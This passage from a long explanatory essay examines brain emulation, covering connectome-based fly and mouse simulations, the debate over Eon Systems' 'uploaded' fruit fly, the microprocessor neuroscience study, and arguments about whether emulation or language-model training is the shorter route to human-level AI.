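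One of the scientists who reviewed the worm-and-fly experiment for the journal eLife called Blue Brain a "failed" mega-project. That is fair judged against Markram's promise, though other researchers do use the project's software and models. Its models also show how much guesswork a detailed simulation involves. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* reproduces the workflow for a 2024 model of rat cortex, whose builders filled gaps by adapting measurements from mice to rats, from adult rats to young ones, and from two parts of the region to all of it. The Allen Institute in Seattle relied more on measurements from the circuit it was modelling. It built a column of mouse visual cortex with about 52,000 detailed neurons and surrounded them with 179,000 simpler ones so that the cells at the edge would receive input.

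The largest simulation of a mouse's cortex so far ran in 2025 on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The University of Electro-Communications (2025), which built it with the Allen Institute, reports that it has almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. GeekWire reports that the program divided each neuron into hundreds of compartments and took at most 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity. A detailed model of part of a rat's cortex needs about six days to simulate ten minutes, about 860 times slower than real time, but it ran on 120 processors, while the mouse simulation used more than 145,000 of Fugaku's computing nodes.

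The Fugaku model covers only the cortex, which has about a seventh of the mouse brain's 70 million neurons. Its connections are fixed, and it lacks neuromodulators such as dopamine and detailed sensory input. The Allen Institute shows it in a resting state, not seeing or doing anything. Its builders worked from databases of cell types and connections between regions, since nobody has mapped a whole mouse cortex neuron by neuron. Anton Arkhipov, who led the Allen Institute's part of the work, told GeekWire that a model can run on a supercomputer and still be unfinished or wrong. He thinks Fugaku could also hold a model of a macaque's brain, which has six billion neurons.

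*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as in a human brain, and 100 trillion synapses on 11.2 million processor cores in Shenzhen. But as in the simulation at Fudan University, the wiring came from MRI scans. To save memory, the program regenerates synapses whenever it needs them instead of storing them all. This works because a rule produced the synapses. A person's real connections follow no such rule, so a computer would have to store them. Markram's deadline has passed, and computers can now run a model of that size, but nobody has the measurements needed to make it a model of a particular person's brain.

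### A fly brain with one adjustable number

The fruit fly *Drosophila* is a better test of what wiring can predict, because researchers have a complete map of its brain and can switch chosen neurons on and off in living flies. Shiu and colleagues built a model from the map, with 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Every neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire unit with the same resting voltage, threshold and time constants. The strength of the connection from one neuron to another is:

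± number of synapses × 0.275 millivolts

The sign is positive if the first neuron excites others and negative if it inhibits them. Software had predicted this from electron microscope images by identifying the chemical each neuron releases. Shiu and colleagues took the other values from earlier research and adjusted only the 0.275. They chose it so that strong activity in the fly's sugar-sensing neurons would make a motor neuron called MN9 fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the base of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. With these values, a resting neuron fires if signals reach it through about 160 excitatory synapses at once, or through fewer if the signals keep coming.

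They had tuned the model to make MN9 respond to sugar, so the response itself proved little. They therefore shuffled the connection strengths at random and repeated the simulation. Sugar activated MN9 every time with the real strengths, but in only one of 100 runs with shuffled strengths. The result therefore depended on the fly's actual wiring, not just on its mixture of strong and weak connections.

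The researchers then used the model to predict whether activating each of 106 types of neuron in the feeding region would make MN9 fire. To test the predictions, they bred flies in which light activates a given type, switched on the light and watched the proboscis.

| Prediction | Flies lifted the proboscis | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| MN9 fires | 10 types | 1 type |
| MN9 does not fire | 4 types | 91 types |

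The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent. Most types do nothing to the proboscis, so always predicting "no" would have been right 87 per cent of the time. The positive predictions are a better test of the model, and 10 of the 11 were correct. Of all 164 predictions that the team could check, about 91 per cent were correct. Excluding this experiment's predictions, the figure was about 84 per cent.

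Some of the predictions were surprising. Earlier work had suggested that one group of taste neurons attracts flies to weak salt solutions, but in the model these neurons suppressed feeding. When the researchers activated them in living flies, the flies extended the proboscis less often to weak sugar but still extended it to strong sugar, as the model had predicted. The model also predicted that only one of two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae would activate a neuron that triggers grooming, and recordings from flies confirmed this. The map alone might suggest that both groups would, because both connect directly to that neuron, the group that activates it through 103 synapses and the other through 78.

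In the model, every neuron is silent until something excites it, whereas many real neurons fire all the time. In a real fly, one inhibitory neuron can quieten another and so release a third. The model has no such background activity to quieten, so it missed a neuron that probably makes flies feed in this way. It also failed with a neuron that seems to work through neuropeptides, which are slower chemical signals. The results also depended on the assumption about glutamate, a chemical that can excite or inhibit neurons. When Shiu and colleagues treated it as excitatory, the false alarms in the feeding experiment rose from 1 to 16 per cent, and bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding. Changing the 0.275 by 30 per cent in either direction did much less harm, reducing accuracy to between 85 and 88 per cent.

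This is the best evidence so far that a wiring map, with very little else, can predict something about behaviour. The evidence covers short routes from a taste or a touch to a movement, in one-second simulations. Shiu and colleagues do not trust the model's exact firing rates, and an emulation would have to get firing rates roughly right throughout the brain for much longer.

### The fly that Eon "uploaded"

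On 8 March 2026, Michael Andregg, head of the San Francisco start-up Eon Systems, announced that his company had uploaded a fruit fly. A video that had already spread widely showed a virtual fly walking through a sandpit to some banana, cleaning itself and eating, beside a flickering picture of a brain. Gizmodo quotes Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder, calling it "a copy of a biological brain".

Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, wrote that the fly had "91% behavior accuracy". He gave no source, but the figure matches the share of correct predictions in the 2024 paper by Philip Shiu, who is now Eon's head of engineering. If it comes from that paper, it does not measure the virtual fly's behavior, because the 2024 model had no body.

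Two days later, Eon Systems explained the simulation in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The company had connected Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of the fly's body with 87 joints. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons, the brain model runs for 15 milliseconds, and the program reads a few of the neurons that normally carry commands out of the brain. The body then moves for 15 milliseconds, and the cycle repeats.

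| In the video | What the brain model does | What comes from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | One type of neuron sets the forward speed | A controller trained to imitate real flies moves the legs |
| Turning | Two types of neuron steer | The same controller |
| Cleaning | Virtual dust activates touch neurons, which activate command neurons | A controller moves the front legs |
| Eating | Sugar activates MN9 | The body model carries out the movement |
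| Seeing | Visual neurons are active but hardly affect behaviour | A separate model of the fly's visual system |

Eon used only a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a real fly's brain, and its engineers manually chose how strongly each one would affect the body. They compared these neurons to a car's steering wheel and pedals, which let someone predict where the car will go without simulating the engine. The comparison is reasonable for predicting a route, but Eon did not simulate any of the roughly 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord (the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord), which correspond to the engine.

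Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* points out that a very short program could replace the brain model: if there is dust, clean; if there is sugar, eat; otherwise walk forward. The video would look much the same. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that a body model which already knows how to walk can turn even badly timed signals into neat steps, and so hide the brain model's mistakes. Kenneth Hayworth, who advises Eon and runs the Brain Preservation Foundation, had told the company not to announce an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*

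Eon admits most of this in its technical account. It calls the visual activity "decorative" and warns against taking the demonstration as proof that wiring alone can produce a fly's whole range of behaviour. Andregg defended the word "upload" by saying there are different levels of upload. Preserving Hope replies that, by that standard, Shiu's model was already a partial upload in 2024, and so is any brain model that uses a wiring map.

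### A complete nervous system that plays Doom

New maps may supply the missing connections between brain and body. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a map of a fly's brain and nerve cord published in *Nature* in June 2026. It suggests that many local circuits throughout the nervous system coordinate behaviour. If so, a model of the brain alone leaves out part of the fly's decision-making as well as the control of its legs.

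In September, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026) mapped the whole central nervous system of a male fly, with 166,691 neurons. It has 125 million connections and is the largest brain map so far, according to *A connectomics milestone* by Google Research, one of the groups involved. Reconstructing it took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*.

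The data are public, and within days programmers had connected simulations of the male fly's nervous system to video games. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reports that a simulation could run Doom and play Super Mario 64. Other programmers had simulations play Minecraft and Beat Saber, a game of hitting blocks in time to music, or trade cryptocurrency.

The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault looked for the code behind these demonstrations and found that most of those he could check did not run all the way from sensing to moving (*Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, 2026). The Beat Saber player was trained so heavily on one song that it could not play others, and it made little use of visual input. Some programmers trained a flexible network on top of the fly's wiring, and others changed the strengths of the fly's connections until the system played well. In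 either case, he writes, the connectome is "beside the point". He thinks that getting from sensing to moving through an unaltered connectome is still a research problem, though he is glad that the public is playing with the data.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Brunton, Abe and colleagues had already shown in March how much a trained network can do. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), they connected the worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly's body. The body's 148 sensors measured the angles and movements of its joints, and the researchers randomly assigned these signals to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. An artificial neural network, the decoder, converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at 42 actuators in the fly's six legs. The researchers trained only the decoder, rewarding it when the legs moved like those of real flies.

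The result walked very realistically, although worms have no legs and move by wriggling. The decoder had learned how to make the legs walk. The worm's wiring only had to pass on enough information about the legs' positions for the decoder to work out the next movement. Brunton, Abe and colleagues think that a randomly connected network would have done just as well.

The experiment shows that lifelike movement is not enough to show that a brain model is good. A part of a system that learns to produce the right behaviour can make up for almost any fault in the rest, and the more flexible that part is, the less the behaviour reveals about the brain. The same problem affects Eon's fly. Eon set the links between brain and body by hand, but the controllers that moved the legs had learned from real flies.

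The three eLife reviewers agreed with the warning but wanted better evidence for it. One asked the team to replace the worm's wiring with a random network, a shuffled connectome or some simpler system, and see whether the fly still walked. Without these controls, the claim that the worm's wiring contributed nothing special is only plausible. The same reviewer complained that the paper overstated how complete fly connectomes are and neglected decades of largely unsatisfying attempts to model the worm.

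Two reviewers doubted that the model was as meaningless as its makers said. Walking and wriggling are both rhythmic, so the decoder might have used a real rhythm in the worm's circuits. Brunton, Abe and colleagues attribute the rhythm in their simulated neurons to signals coming back from the stepping legs, which weakens this objection but does not rule it out. One reviewer suspected that a worm's wiring would help much less with a task such as navigating by sight. The same reviewer asked how anyone could have recognised the model as useless if its makers had not known from the start. The model's makers have not yet revised the paper.

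Eon has partly conceded the point. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Shiu said that Eon's fly is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he would prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. He said the company had wanted to show that this was exciting and no longer science fiction. Srinivas Turaga, who models fly brains at the Janelia Research Campus, said that any random network connected to the same body in this way might make it walk, and that Eon had not published enough for anyone to tell whether its model is better than a random one.

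### What a convincing test would be

The wrong brain should fail a good test of an emulation. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths in their model, its response to sugar disappeared. Eon could run the same test on its virtual fly. If the fly still found the banana with shuffled wiring, or with a worm's wiring, the video would be evidence only about the body model.

Researchers also have to compare activity inside the emulated brain with that in a living fly's. A fly has a ring of neurons that works as a compass, with a patch of activity that moves round the ring as the fly turns. The Carboncopies Foundation would check whether an emulation's compass works the same way, and whether its neural activity matches a living fly's when the fly is doing nothing in particular. The emulated fly's behaviour should also change with its internal state. A hungry fly reacts to sugar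 differently from a full one, but Eon's model has almost no such states.

The hardest test is whether an emulation has kept an individual's memories. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed checking this in a trained animal. Suppose researchers train ten flies to avoid one of two smells, tossing a coin to choose the smell for each fly. A second team, which isn't told the results of the tosses, scans the brains, builds ten emulations and records which smell each one avoids. A generic model of a fly would be right about half the time. The chance of getting all ten right by luck is 1 in 1,024, and a trained decoder couldn't improve those odds because it would have no information about the tosses. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the scan might have missed the physical traces of the memory even if the rest of the model was good.

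No current model is close to passing. The connections in Shiu's model never change, and Andregg acknowledged that Eon's fly cannot form long-term memories. The mouse cortex simulated on Fugaku can't either. This may matter less for a fly than for larger animals. Mineault notes that brain wiring varies little between flies and largely determines what they do, whereas much more depends on learning in a mammal's cortex.

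## Would copying a brain or a found machine avoid the hard part?

People who copied a brain or a found thinking machine wouldn't need a theory of intelligence, the lack of which defeated the AI researchers of the 1960s. But they would have to describe the original completely enough for a computer to run it, which is also hard. Nobody has emulated even a worm, though people who favour copying a brain can reply that the problem is a shortage of data that better microscopes and more money would fix.

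### Copying without understanding

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson compared copying a brain to moving software from one kind of computer to another. Suppose a bank depends on a forty-year-old program whose programmers have all died. The bank could pay people to study what the program does and write a new one, which is like building AI from scratch. It could also pay for an emulator, a program that makes a new computer behave like the old one, and run the old program on it unchanged. The emulator's author has to know how the old computer carries out each instruction, but doesn't need to know anything about banking. Hanson made the same comparison many years later in an interview with Horgan, *When Simulations Replace Reality*.

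In a brain, small units such as synapses, cells or clusters of cells take the place of the old computer's instructions. Hanson imagined that researchers would find good enough rules for how each unit changes in response to its neighbours. They would then take a brain apart and record every unit, its state and its connections. He thought such rules must exist, because physics and biochemistry work locally and small disturbances don't upset a brain, but he admitted they might be hard to find. He expected a copy that fell slightly short to fail badly. A copy with faulty hormonal control of its emotions, for example, would probably go mad or attempt suicide.

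Hanson wrote that people can move software without understanding it, provided "one understands the language it was written in". Claude Shannon had made much the same point in 1961, in remarks that Muehlhauser quotes. Shannon said that a computer with enough memory can imitate any other machine, so if the brain is a machine, a computer can in principle imitate it exactly. But he added that the imitation usually runs far more slowly than the original, and that somebody has to describe the original "exactly, and in all detail". Nobody could do that for a brain. In 1963 he wrote that even if engineers had ten billion circuit elements, they would not know how to connect them to simulate one.

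Hanson asked for less than Shannon, since a "good enough" model can contain errors. Shannon gave this some support when he noted that one wrong connection generally makes a computer malfunction, whereas a brain keeps working when many of its parts fail. Researchers have filled part of the gap Shannon described by mapping the fruit fly's wiring, but the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* still lists working out a neuron's function from its structure as an unsolved problem.

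### A chip that researchers could copy but not explain

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the methods of neuroscience on a machine that engineers already understand completely. They chose the MOS 6502, a 1975 processor that ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, Atari's video game console. A group called Visual6502 had already mapped the processor much as neuroscientists map a brain. The group stripped the casing from several chips with hot sulphuric acid, photographed them through microscopes, and traced the wiring with software and human judgement. The resulting map contained 3,510 transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, and all the connections between them.

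The simulation built from the map worked as a copy. It gave the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, and it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The programmers could build it because they knew both the wiring and how a transistor responds to its inputs, as Shannon's proviso requires. As he also warned, the simulation was slow. It ran 1,000 clock cycles a second, compared with about a million on the original. That was too slow for anyone to play the games, so Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds of each.

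They now had a complete wiring map and a complete recording, which no neuroscientist has for any brain. In one experiment they damaged the transistors one at a time, by fixing each in the "on" position, and checked whether the games could still draw their first picture. Damage to 1,565 transistors made no difference, while damage to 1,560 others stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two games, and 186 for only one. (The published counts add up to one more than 3,510.)

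Each of the 186 transistors helps with some simple operation, such as adding two numbers, that one game happened to need and the others didn't. A neuroscientist who found the same pattern in a brain might wrongly conclude that some of the 186 were "Donkey Kong transistors". Similarly, a typewriter with a broken Q key can't type "Qatar", but the key isn't specific to that word.

The other methods also produced results that looked meaningful and explained little.

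| Method | Result on the chip | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sort the parts by their connections | Several "types" of transistor | The chip has one physical type |
| Compare each part's activity with the picture | A few transistors closely followed the brightness of the latest dot | The five examples shown had no direct role in setting brightness |
| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms much like those in brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
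| Test whether one region's past activity helps predict another's | Some true influences, but in Pitfall the method missed the accumulator's effect on the registers | The accumulator and registers, which both store numbers, affect each other |
| Reduce all the activity to six patterns | Some patterns matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | Both signals are real, but they say little about how the chip computes |

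Jonas and Kording recognised the clock only because they could compare the six patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew, and nobody has a list like that for a brain.

The test was limited because it covered only the opening seconds of three games, which use only some of what a processor can do. Jonas and Kording say they would have learned more from damaging transistors if the chip had been repeating a single operation. They also grant that brain regions may be more specialised than parts of a processor. But in most ways the chip was easier to study than a brain because it had only one type of part, no randomness, and wiring that could be fully inspected. Jonas and Kording blame the methods rather than the researchers. Someone who already knew that processors contain adding circuits could have looked for them.

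This supports Hanson's argument, because the simulation ran without help from any of these analyses. But mistakes are hard to find in a copy of something you don't understand. If the simulated chip had failed to start a game, the analyses would hardly have helped anyone find out why. People who model worms and flies have this problem now. The worm brain that walked in a fly's body showed that they can't rely on lifelike behaviour to tell them when they have succeeded. A copier who doesn't know what the parts are for also can't tell which ones are safe to leave out, so the copy has to include everything that might matter.

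### A machine that somebody found

The people who mapped the 6502 had advantages that the finder of an alien machine, or one from the future, would lack. They had spare chips to dissolve, and they knew what a transistor was. Their microscopes could not capture one layer of the chip, so they worked out another 1,018 transistors from the surrounding circuit, which they could do only because they knew how engineers design such circuits. The programmers also had copies of the games, which were on separate chips and without which even a perfect model of the processor would have had nothing to run.

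Suppose a physicist in 1900 had found a 6502 processor. Its metal lines are several thousandths of a millimetre wide, so the microscopes of the day could have shown most of the pattern. But engineers didn't build the first transistor until 1947, and the physicist would not have known that traces of impurity let silicon act as a switch. The physicist could have drawn the wiring without understanding the parts it connected. Making a second chip would have been harder still, because it requires extremely pure silicon, and examining the first chip would not have revealed how to purify it. A modern AI processor would be far harder to understand and copy, because it has billions of transistors and details much smaller than a wavelength of visible light.

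If the machine had learned its abilities, copying its circuits would not be enough either. A neural network's abilities are stored in its connection strengths, and the processor that runs it is much the same as one that runs a video game. Some kinds of memory also lose their contents when the power goes off. The engineer in *Terminator 2*, who had a broken chip, might therefore have recovered a very good processor without any of the abilities the machine had learned.

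Copying works best when the found mind is a program for a computer that people already understand. Anyone can download the connection strengths of Meta's Llama 3 and run the model without knowing what any of them does, because the arithmetic that uses them is public. The aliens in *A for Andromeda* make similar copying possible by first sending a design for the computer.

Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, compared copying a brain to theft. If an advanced civilisation kept its nanotechnology in a locked store nearby, people might improve their lock-picking for years without getting anything, then get everything at once. She thought brain emulation could produce a similar jump, whereas most technologies improve gradually. The comparison works well for gaining access, but the thieves would still have to work out how to use what they found. For a brain, that includes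 working out Shannon's missing description of how each part behaves.

### Is the genome a shorter description?

A simple model of an adult human brain would fill more than a petabyte, but every brain grows from a much smaller set of instructions. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to record:

3.1 × 10⁹ × 2 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 775 million bytes, or 775 megabytes

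In 2010 Ray Kurzweil used a rounded version of this figure to argue that the brain's design is fairly simple. Much of the genome is repetitive, so he estimated that it would compress to about 50 million bytes. He assigned half of that, 25 million bytes, to the brain and equated it with a million lines of code.

The biologist P. Z. Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, replied that the brain's design is not in the genome. The genome holds instructions for which proteins cells should make and when. A brain forms as billions of cells respond to one another and to their surroundings, and anyone who wanted to grow one from the code would have to simulate all of those interactions. Myers gave the example of RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids, which comes to about 12 bytes by Kurzweil's accounting. Its role depends on how it interacts with three other proteins, which biologists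 discovered by experiment, not by reading the sequence.

Part of Myers's case is out of date, because he pointed out that nobody could predict how a protein folds from its sequence, and DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved that problem in 2020. But a protein's shape doesn't reveal everything it does in a living cell. Myers correctly predicted that in 2020 no computer would be able to take an unknown sequence and work out all of the protein's functions.

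Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to work out the brain from the genome. He had meant only to rebut people who thought a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code. He added that the brain is highly repetitive. The cerebellum, for instance, repeats a module of four neuron types about ten billion times. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) points out that he and Myers agreed that nobody could reverse-engineer a brain from its genome, and disagreed only about what the genome's size implies. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, said it implies very little. He wrote that counting the transistors in an Intel processor doesn't show how much information is in the operating systems and games that run on it. He also argued that neurons of the same type differ in important ways that the genome does not specify.

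Myers is right about adult brains. A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses, and the genome has 6.2 billion bits, or one bit for every 27,000 synapses. Most of the detail must come from growth, chance and experience, so no one could copy a particular person's brain, or even a typical adult's, from DNA. Simulating a brain's growth, with the chemistry of billions of cells over many months, would probably also take far more computing power than simulating the finished brain.

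Kurzweil has a better case if the question is how much an engineer would have to invent. A newborn baby can do very little, but it can learn to speak and, in some cases, to do physics. The inherited instructions for that ability take up less than a gigabyte, though they work only inside a living cell, which is itself complicated. So the design of a system that can learn as people do may be short, but it could still be hard to find. A typical encryption key is only 32 bytes long, yet it has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, far too many for any computer to try.

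### Would brain-inspired AI come first?

An engineer who wants to build AI doesn't need to copy the whole brain. If neuroscientists discovered the exact rule by which synapses store memories, an AI company could try it in a neural network right away, while anyone building an emulation would still have to measure trillions of synapses. Nick Bostrom made a similar argument in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation. He thought programmers might learn enough of the brain's basic principles to build "neuromorphic AI", which borrows from biology without reproducing it faithfully. Even a crude emulation would require more knowledge than that, so he expected work on emulation to "spill over into neuromorphic AI" before an emulation succeeded.

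Bostrom did not welcome AI that borrowed from the brain. He compared it to passing an exam by copying a classmate's answers, since programmers could succeed without really understanding what they had built. Eth (2017) distinguishes AI built from the ground up, brain-inspired AI and emulation, and notes that Bostrom considered the brain-inspired kind the least safe of the three. In the discussion Grace led, Paul Christiano also doubted that emulation would come first. He saw a continuum between learning a few principles from brains and copying them in detail, with many useful stopping points.

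Hanson disagreed, because he thought the brain's principles would be extremely hard to extract. In *Critical take on The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) asked readers to imagine having dozens of tangled financial programs from decades ago, but only as object code, the raw instructions the machine runs, without the readable version the programmers wrote. It would be very hard to learn from these how to write a general financial program, though anyone with the right emulator could run them. Jonas and Kording's results support him on this point, since they had complete data on a far simpler system and still could not extract its principles.

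In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson estimated that ordinary AI research would need two to four centuries to reach human level in a typical subfield at past rates of progress. He guessed that brain emulations would arrive within about a century, and doubted that studying them would even double the speed of AI research. But they might shorten the wait by making the economy grow faster. If the economy doubles every fifteen years, three centuries of progress correspond to 20 doublings. If emulations appeared halfway through, ten doublings would remain, and an economy of emulations that doubled every month would complete them in ten months. Hanson still considered those ten months a whole era, because he expected emulations to think so fast that they would live through many centuries in that time.

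There are few historical examples of engineers copying something before they understood it. The builders of the first aeroplanes learned how wings produce lift, then used fixed wings and propellers instead of feathers and flapping. Cars don't reproduce horses' muscles. Grace could not think of anything besides the brain that people try to copy closely from an animal without understanding it. Gardeners copied apple trees by grafting long before anyone knew about genes, but the tree's own cells grow the copy, whereas a brain emulator has to replace every working part with something else.

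These comparisons would fail if intelligence had no equivalent of lift, only thousands of unrelated tricks that evolution accumulated. In that case, copying might be the only way to get them all. The essay *Foom & Doom 1* argues the opposite, that intelligence has a fairly simple core which AI researchers have not yet found. It cites the human brain as proof that such a design exists, and predicts that AI based on it would need far less computing power to train than language models do. People do learn from much less text than language models, but this doesn't prove that the reason is simple.

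So far, events have fit Bostrom's order better than Hanson's. Artificial neural networks began as a rough imitation of real neurons, and recordings from the visual cortex of cats, made around 1960, inspired the layered design of early vision networks. Brain-inspired AI in this loose sense arrived decades ago and led to the systems of 2026, including GPT-6 Astra, which did not require scanning a brain. The ideas came from ordinary neuroscience rather than attempts at emulation, and engineers developed them mostly by experimenting on computers.

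Hanson's forecast of centuries now looks much too long. *From Poetry to Programming*, from The Cognitive Revolution, reproduces an outline of an interview in which he discusses full human-level AI in the next 60 to 90 years. His claim about the order isn't strictly refuted, since people still dispute whether any existing system is at human level. But AI appears to be well ahead of brain modelling. A mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude has proved the Riemann hypothesis, while the best brain models can predict whether a fly will extend its proboscis.

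### When emulation might arrive

Forecasts for human brain emulation are spread over most of a century, and few people have made them.

| Forecaster | Human brain emulation |
|---|---|
| Max Schons, 2025 | Late 2040s if all goes well, possibly 20 to 50 years later |
| Allen Institute, 2026 | A few decades away |
| Anders Sandberg | Even odds by 2064 that the technology exists |
| Robin Hanson | Within about a century |

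Sandberg's date comes from *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, which lists scanning, the interpretation of scans and perhaps computing power as what is still missing. In 2010, Kurzweil predicted something easier, that people would understand the brain's basic principles by about 2030. Skepticblog noted that "basic principles" is vague enough for him to claim he was right at almost any time.

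Schons's most optimistic date is close to 2050, the median date for AGI from the cautious panel of AI experts questioned in spring 2026, who assumed that AGI would arrive this century. Most other forecasts put AGI earlier. For emulation to come first, AI progress would probably have to stall for decades, or governments would have to stop it, while brain research continued.

AI could make brain emulation possible sooner, but much of the remaining work is physical. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* assumes that superintelligent AI would trace neurons at almost no cost and design better experiments. Preparing the tissue would still take at least several weeks, and neurons grown in a dish to study how synapses change need months to mature. Researchers would also want to test the whole process on mice first. Scanning one human brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes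 and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers, and doing so in three months would take about four times as many of each.

That estimate assumes a superintelligent AI already exists. If emulation needs that AI's help to arrive soon, it can't be a shortcut to the first human-level AI.

The first emulations would also be very expensive to run. The same essay's central estimate is 20,000 processors of the type that AI companies used in 2023 for one emulation thinking at normal human speed. By a forecast that the author cites, the world would have the equivalent of 40 million such processors at the end of 2026:

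40,000,000 ÷ 20,000 = 2,000 emulated people

All the world's AI computing power would support about as many emulated brains as there are people in a large village. By comparison, the connection strengths of the largest Llama 3 model fit in the memory of about ten AI processors. Better programs and chips would make emulations cheaper, but they would do the same for AI, and the essay's author doubts that emulations will ever compete with purpose-built AI for intellectual work.

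## Was human writing the shortcut that worked?

The leading AI systems of 2026 were trained on an enormous amount of human writing, which language models imitate without copying the structure of the brain. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) notes that such models equal or beat people at many language tasks but work very differently inside, and that they can fail after small changes to a task that a person would hardly notice. Even so, no other shortcut has yet produced a machine that serious researchers call AGI.

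### Turing's child machine

Alan Turing proposed something similar in 1950, as a quicker method than having sixty programmers write an adult mind by hand. He reasoned that an adult's mind results from its state at birth, its education and its other experience. Programmers would only need to write the first part, a child machine, and then teach it. Turing compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets".

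Turing did not expect the first child machine to learn well. An experimenter would teach one, see how it did, and try another. Turing likened this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, because someone who can see why a machine fails can choose a change that is likely to help.

Turing also saw that rewards and punishments could be only part of the teaching. If a teacher has no other way to communicate, the amount of information the pupil receives can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover the words of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. Turing therefore proposed adding an "unemotional" channel, a symbolic language in which the teacher could give the machine orders. He expected a teacher to instruct the machine,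 whereas modern developers train models on large collections of human writing.

### Predicting the next word

During the first stage of training, a language model reads a passage one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each point it gives every possible next token a probability. The training program then checks how much probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The average error, called the loss, is:

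*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σₜ log₂ *p*(*w*ₜ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₜ₋₁)

Here *N* is the number of tokens, and *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token *w*ₜ based on all the earlier ones. The logarithm is base 2, so the loss is in bits. A correct token with a probability of 1 adds nothing, one with a probability of a half adds 1 bit, and one with a probability of a quarter adds 2 bits.

Suppose the model is predicting the last word of "The glass fell off the table and broke". If it has learned only grammar, it might give equal probability to 1,024 verbs, and its loss on "broke" would be 10 bits. If it has also learned what happens to glasses that fall, it might give "broke" a probability of a half, and the loss would be 1 bit. Training adjusts the connection strengths to reduce the loss, so it favours any knowledge that improves the model's predictions of the next word. In a page of solved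 equations, for example, a model that can do algebra will predict the answers better than one that can't.

Memorising the text would also reduce the loss, but a network has too little room to memorise most of it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy*, made the comparison for a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion connection strengths. At 16 bits each, the calculation is:

70 × 10⁹ × 16 bits ÷ (15 × 10¹² tokens) = about 0.07 bits per token

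Even well-compressed text needs far more than that. The network can memorise passages that appear very often, but for the rest it has to find patterns that hold across many texts.

Models trained only on old documents show how much predicting text depends on knowing about the world. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measures the loss of several such models in bits per byte, where a byte is roughly one letter of English.

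| Model | Training text ends | Loss on material from before that date | Loss on later material |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 |
| Talkie | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion connection strengths) | 2023 | 0.855 | 1.214 |

For a passage of 100 letters, TypewriterLM's loss rises by about 37 bits, which means it assigns the later passage a probability about a hundred billion times lower. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) tested its 1930 model on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. The model's prediction error rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Some of the rise probably comes from new words and changes in style, so these figures don't measure ignorance of events alone.

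### Does language bring generality?

Blaise Agüera y Arcas believes that this one training task leads to general intelligence. He told Musser that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a machine that masters it gains a much broader capacity. In people, language is a separate faculty, and someone who loses the ability to speak or understand words after brain damage may still play chess, do mathematics and compose music. But Agüera y Arcas sees no clean division between language and reasoning in a language model, and a model can call on other programs where it is weak.

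His argument explains how practice at a single task could produce so many abilities, but it doesn't show that the method is good. Joscha Bach, who objects to how much text these models need, expects a truly intelligent system to be more compact than a person and still learn and reason better.

Some linguists make a related complaint. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) argues that children can learn a language from little input because they have an internal system for building structured thoughts. On this view, sentences are the flattened output of that system, and a model that analyses vast numbers of them reveals nothing about the system itself. But *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) describes a shared research task in which models learned robust facts about language from about as much text as a person encounters. Models therefore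 don't seem to need the whole internet to learn grammar, though they may need most of that text to learn about everything else people write about.

### What a diary leaves out

A model trained on a woman's diary would probably invent a childhood holiday, because copying output has a limit. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* attributes this limit to an information bottleneck. The diary contains far less information than anyone would need to work out the state of the brain that wrote it, so many different brains could have produced the same pages.

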